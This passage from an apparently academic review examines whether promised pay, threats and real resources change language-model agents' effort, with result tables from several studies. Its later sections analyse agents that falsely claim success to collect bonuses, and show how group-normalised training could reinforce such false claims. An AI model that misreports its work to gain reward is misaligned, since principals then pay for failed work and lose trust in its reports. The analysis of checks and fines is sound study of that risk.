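In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2024) study a related problem with simpler pay, in which each agent gets a fixed share of what the principal earns. The principal also decides how many agents to add. Testing a contract requires retraining the whole team, so their method predicts which contracts are most worth trying. Sreenivas and Larson's more recent learning client works with real language models, but it sets one share for the whole job and has no steps to plan for.

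### Promises in a prompt

Sreenivas and Larson also replaced the operator's bandit program with larger language models. In the prompt, they gave each model the share, the token costs and the last 20 rounds, and told it to maximise net profit. All three models chose the more expensive option more often as the share rose, but bought fewer tokens than would have been best. A sum of money in a prompt can therefore change what a model does if the prompt makes profit the goal and leaves the model a choice that affects profit, but prompts that promise a tip usually do neither.

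Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested promised pay on 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a table and copying distorted text. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of pay | 68.5% |
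| No pay for performance | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", no pay | 68.6% |
| "You are a human participant", $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each prompt produced 3,680 answers, enough to rule out a large average effect. Some of the printed p-values exceed 1, which is impossible, so the estimates and standard errors are a safer guide. Based on these, the effect of offering $0.50, compared with stating that there is no pay, is between roughly −1 and +2 percentage points. The results for individual models are much less precise. With 20 attempts per prompt, a model that solved a task half the time would have had to improve by about 30 percentage points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

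Half of the tasks also left little room for improvement. When pay was not mentioned, the models averaged between 90% and 100% on addition, finding pairs of numbers, decoding letters and completing sequences. Perfect scores on all four would have raised the overall average by only 2.3 points. The other four tasks averaged between 25% and 77%. A gain of five points on each would have raised the overall average by 2.5 points, slightly more than the largest gain consistent with the data.

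The token limit could have hidden a model's reaction to the promise. Belotti and colleagues allowed 2,048 tokens per answer, including the reasoning, and counted longer answers as wrong. They also set the reasoning effort to "high" for models that had that setting. If the promise led a model to reason longer, the model might have exceeded the limit and lost accuracy. Token counts for each prompt would show whether this happened, but the paper reports only accuracy.

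Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust, because the architecture fixes the computation for each query. The architecture does fix the computation for each token, but a reasoning model also determines how many tokens it writes, and length penalties change that number a great deal. A simpler explanation is that every prompt, with or without pay, included an instruction to be as accurate as possible, so the bonus gave the model no reason to do anything different.

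In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) compared promised pay with real resources in 240 runs. The 60 tasks fell into four groups of 15: scheduling meetings, filtering tables, answering questions about documents and planning projects. Half of the runs used a neutral prompt. The other half told the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. Separately, half of the runs used a small model with 1,200 tokens for reasoning and one attempt. The rest used a larger model and 3,000 tokens for the more valuable tasks, plus an outside check and a second attempt after a failure.

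| Prompt and resources | Success, all tasks | Success, scheduling | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, small | 90.0% | 60% | 823 | 0.82 |
| Promise and threat, small | 86.7% | 53% | 879 | 0.88 |
| Neutral, generous | 100% | 100% | 1,103 | 3.96 |
| Promise and threat, generous | 100% | 100% | 1,062 | 3.71 |

The promise had no detectable effect (p = 0.62), but the experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. With the neutral prompt, the small model failed only six tasks. A paired test like Su's can reach p < 0.05 only if at least six tasks change in the same direction, so the promise would have had to correct all six failures without causing a new one. In the generous set-up, every answer was already correct.

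With the neutral prompt, the extra resources raised success on scheduling from 60% to 100% (p = 0.032). Su's abstract gives a p-value of 0.008 for this rise, but that figure comes from the runs with the promise. The experiment did not separate the effects of the larger model, the longer reasoning, the check and the second attempt. The resources were not an incentive in the usual sense, because the model did not earn them by doing well. Runs with the extra resources cost 4.8 times as much, assuming the larger model's tokens are four times as expensive, and the value delivered per unit of cost fell from 6.64 to 1.62.

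Su cites *Large Language Models Understand and Can be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), in which emotional appeals changed models' outputs. The agents in *GRACE-DS* did worse work when their prompt told them to maximise their reward. Neither study tested promised money, but both suggest that a null result for one sentence about a bonus may not hold for every prompt about incentives. Neither Belotti and colleagues nor Su offered different sums for different tasks under a shared token budget, which would have given the models something to trade off.

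### Paying on the agent's own claim

A bonus for success requires someone to verify that the agent succeeded. If the principal relies on the agent's own report, the bonus no longer depends on the work. For example, suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3e, where e is its effort, and effort reduces its payoff by e²/2. A bonus of 1 for verified success leads to an effort of 0.3 and a success rate of 59%. If the bonus depends only on the agent's claim, the agent makes no effort and always claims success, so it collects the bonus every time despite succeeding only half the time. If the principal catches a fraction s of false claims and withholds the bonus for them, the agent's effort is 0.3s. Adding a base payment doesn't change any of these results.

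Su's simulation of a personal assistant makes the same idea part of a larger system. Su compared four schemes across 20 simulated histories, each containing 3,000 tasks of differing value and difficulty. The first gave the agent a fixed set-up and no bonus. The second added a bonus of half the task's value whenever the agent claimed success. The third combined a base allocation with a bonus for verified success and paid for a check on every task. The fourth, the full system, also chose the model and other resources for each task and gave the agent more permissions as its record improved.

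| Scheme | Verified success | False claims | Value per unit of cost | Net value after pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 7.09 | 5,269 |
| Bonus on the agent's claim | 54.7% | 33.3% | 7.12 | −3,166 |
| Base plus bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 14.8% | 5.06 | −766 |
| Full system | 81.1% | 11.5% | 16.67 | 6,986 |

The bonus on claims did not improve success compared with no bonus, and paying it turned the principal's gain into a loss. Base pay plus a verified bonus improved success, but the principal still lost money because it paid for both the bonuses and the checks.

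Su's simulation used formulas he or she wrote for how agents respond to pay, and no agent was a language model or learned from rewards. The results therefore test whether the mechanism is coherent under those formulas and are not evidence about trained behaviour. Su acknowledges this limit for real-world effects, but several findings also follow directly from the inputs. The formula for false claims depends on checking and not on the bonus, so the first two schemes had to have about the same rate of false claims. Su reports that effort without a bonus halves every 41.5 tasks, which is close to the half-life of 41.6 (60·ln 2) implied by the decay constant of 60 tasks in the parameter list. Only the agent in the full system has a built-in liking for effort, which is strong enough on its own to produce an effort of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

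Pay also accounts for little of the full system's advantage. The agent's average effort of 0.556 can raise the chance of success by at most about 4 percentage points, but success was 27 points higher than without a bonus. Most of the gain came from matching resources and permissions to tasks. When Su gave every task the largest model instead, success rose to 89.6%, but the value per unit of cost fell from 16.67 to 3.56. Raising the base payment or the bonus by half made no clear difference.

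A trained agent would probably respond to payment based on claims more strongly than Su's simulated agent, because training can raise its rate of false claims. Suppose an agent fails all four attempts in a group, but claims success in two and earns 1 for each, and admits failure in the other two and earns 0. Group-normalised training gives the attempts advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so it reinforces the false claims as strongly as it would reinforce correct work in a group with two real successes.

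Checks reduce this incentive, and several independent checks reduce it quickly. If two checks each catch 60% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, only 16% of false claims get past both. Xu and colleagues add a fine for the employee who approves defective work. They set the fine so that its amount multiplied by the chance of an audit equals the damage a defect causes. If a defect causes 50 units of damage and the client audits one delivery in ten, the fine has to be 500 units. The employee then expects to pay for the damage on average, and so has the same reason to check as the client. A developer can easily subtract 500 from a training reward, but a client may be unable to collect such a fine from an employee or a small operator.
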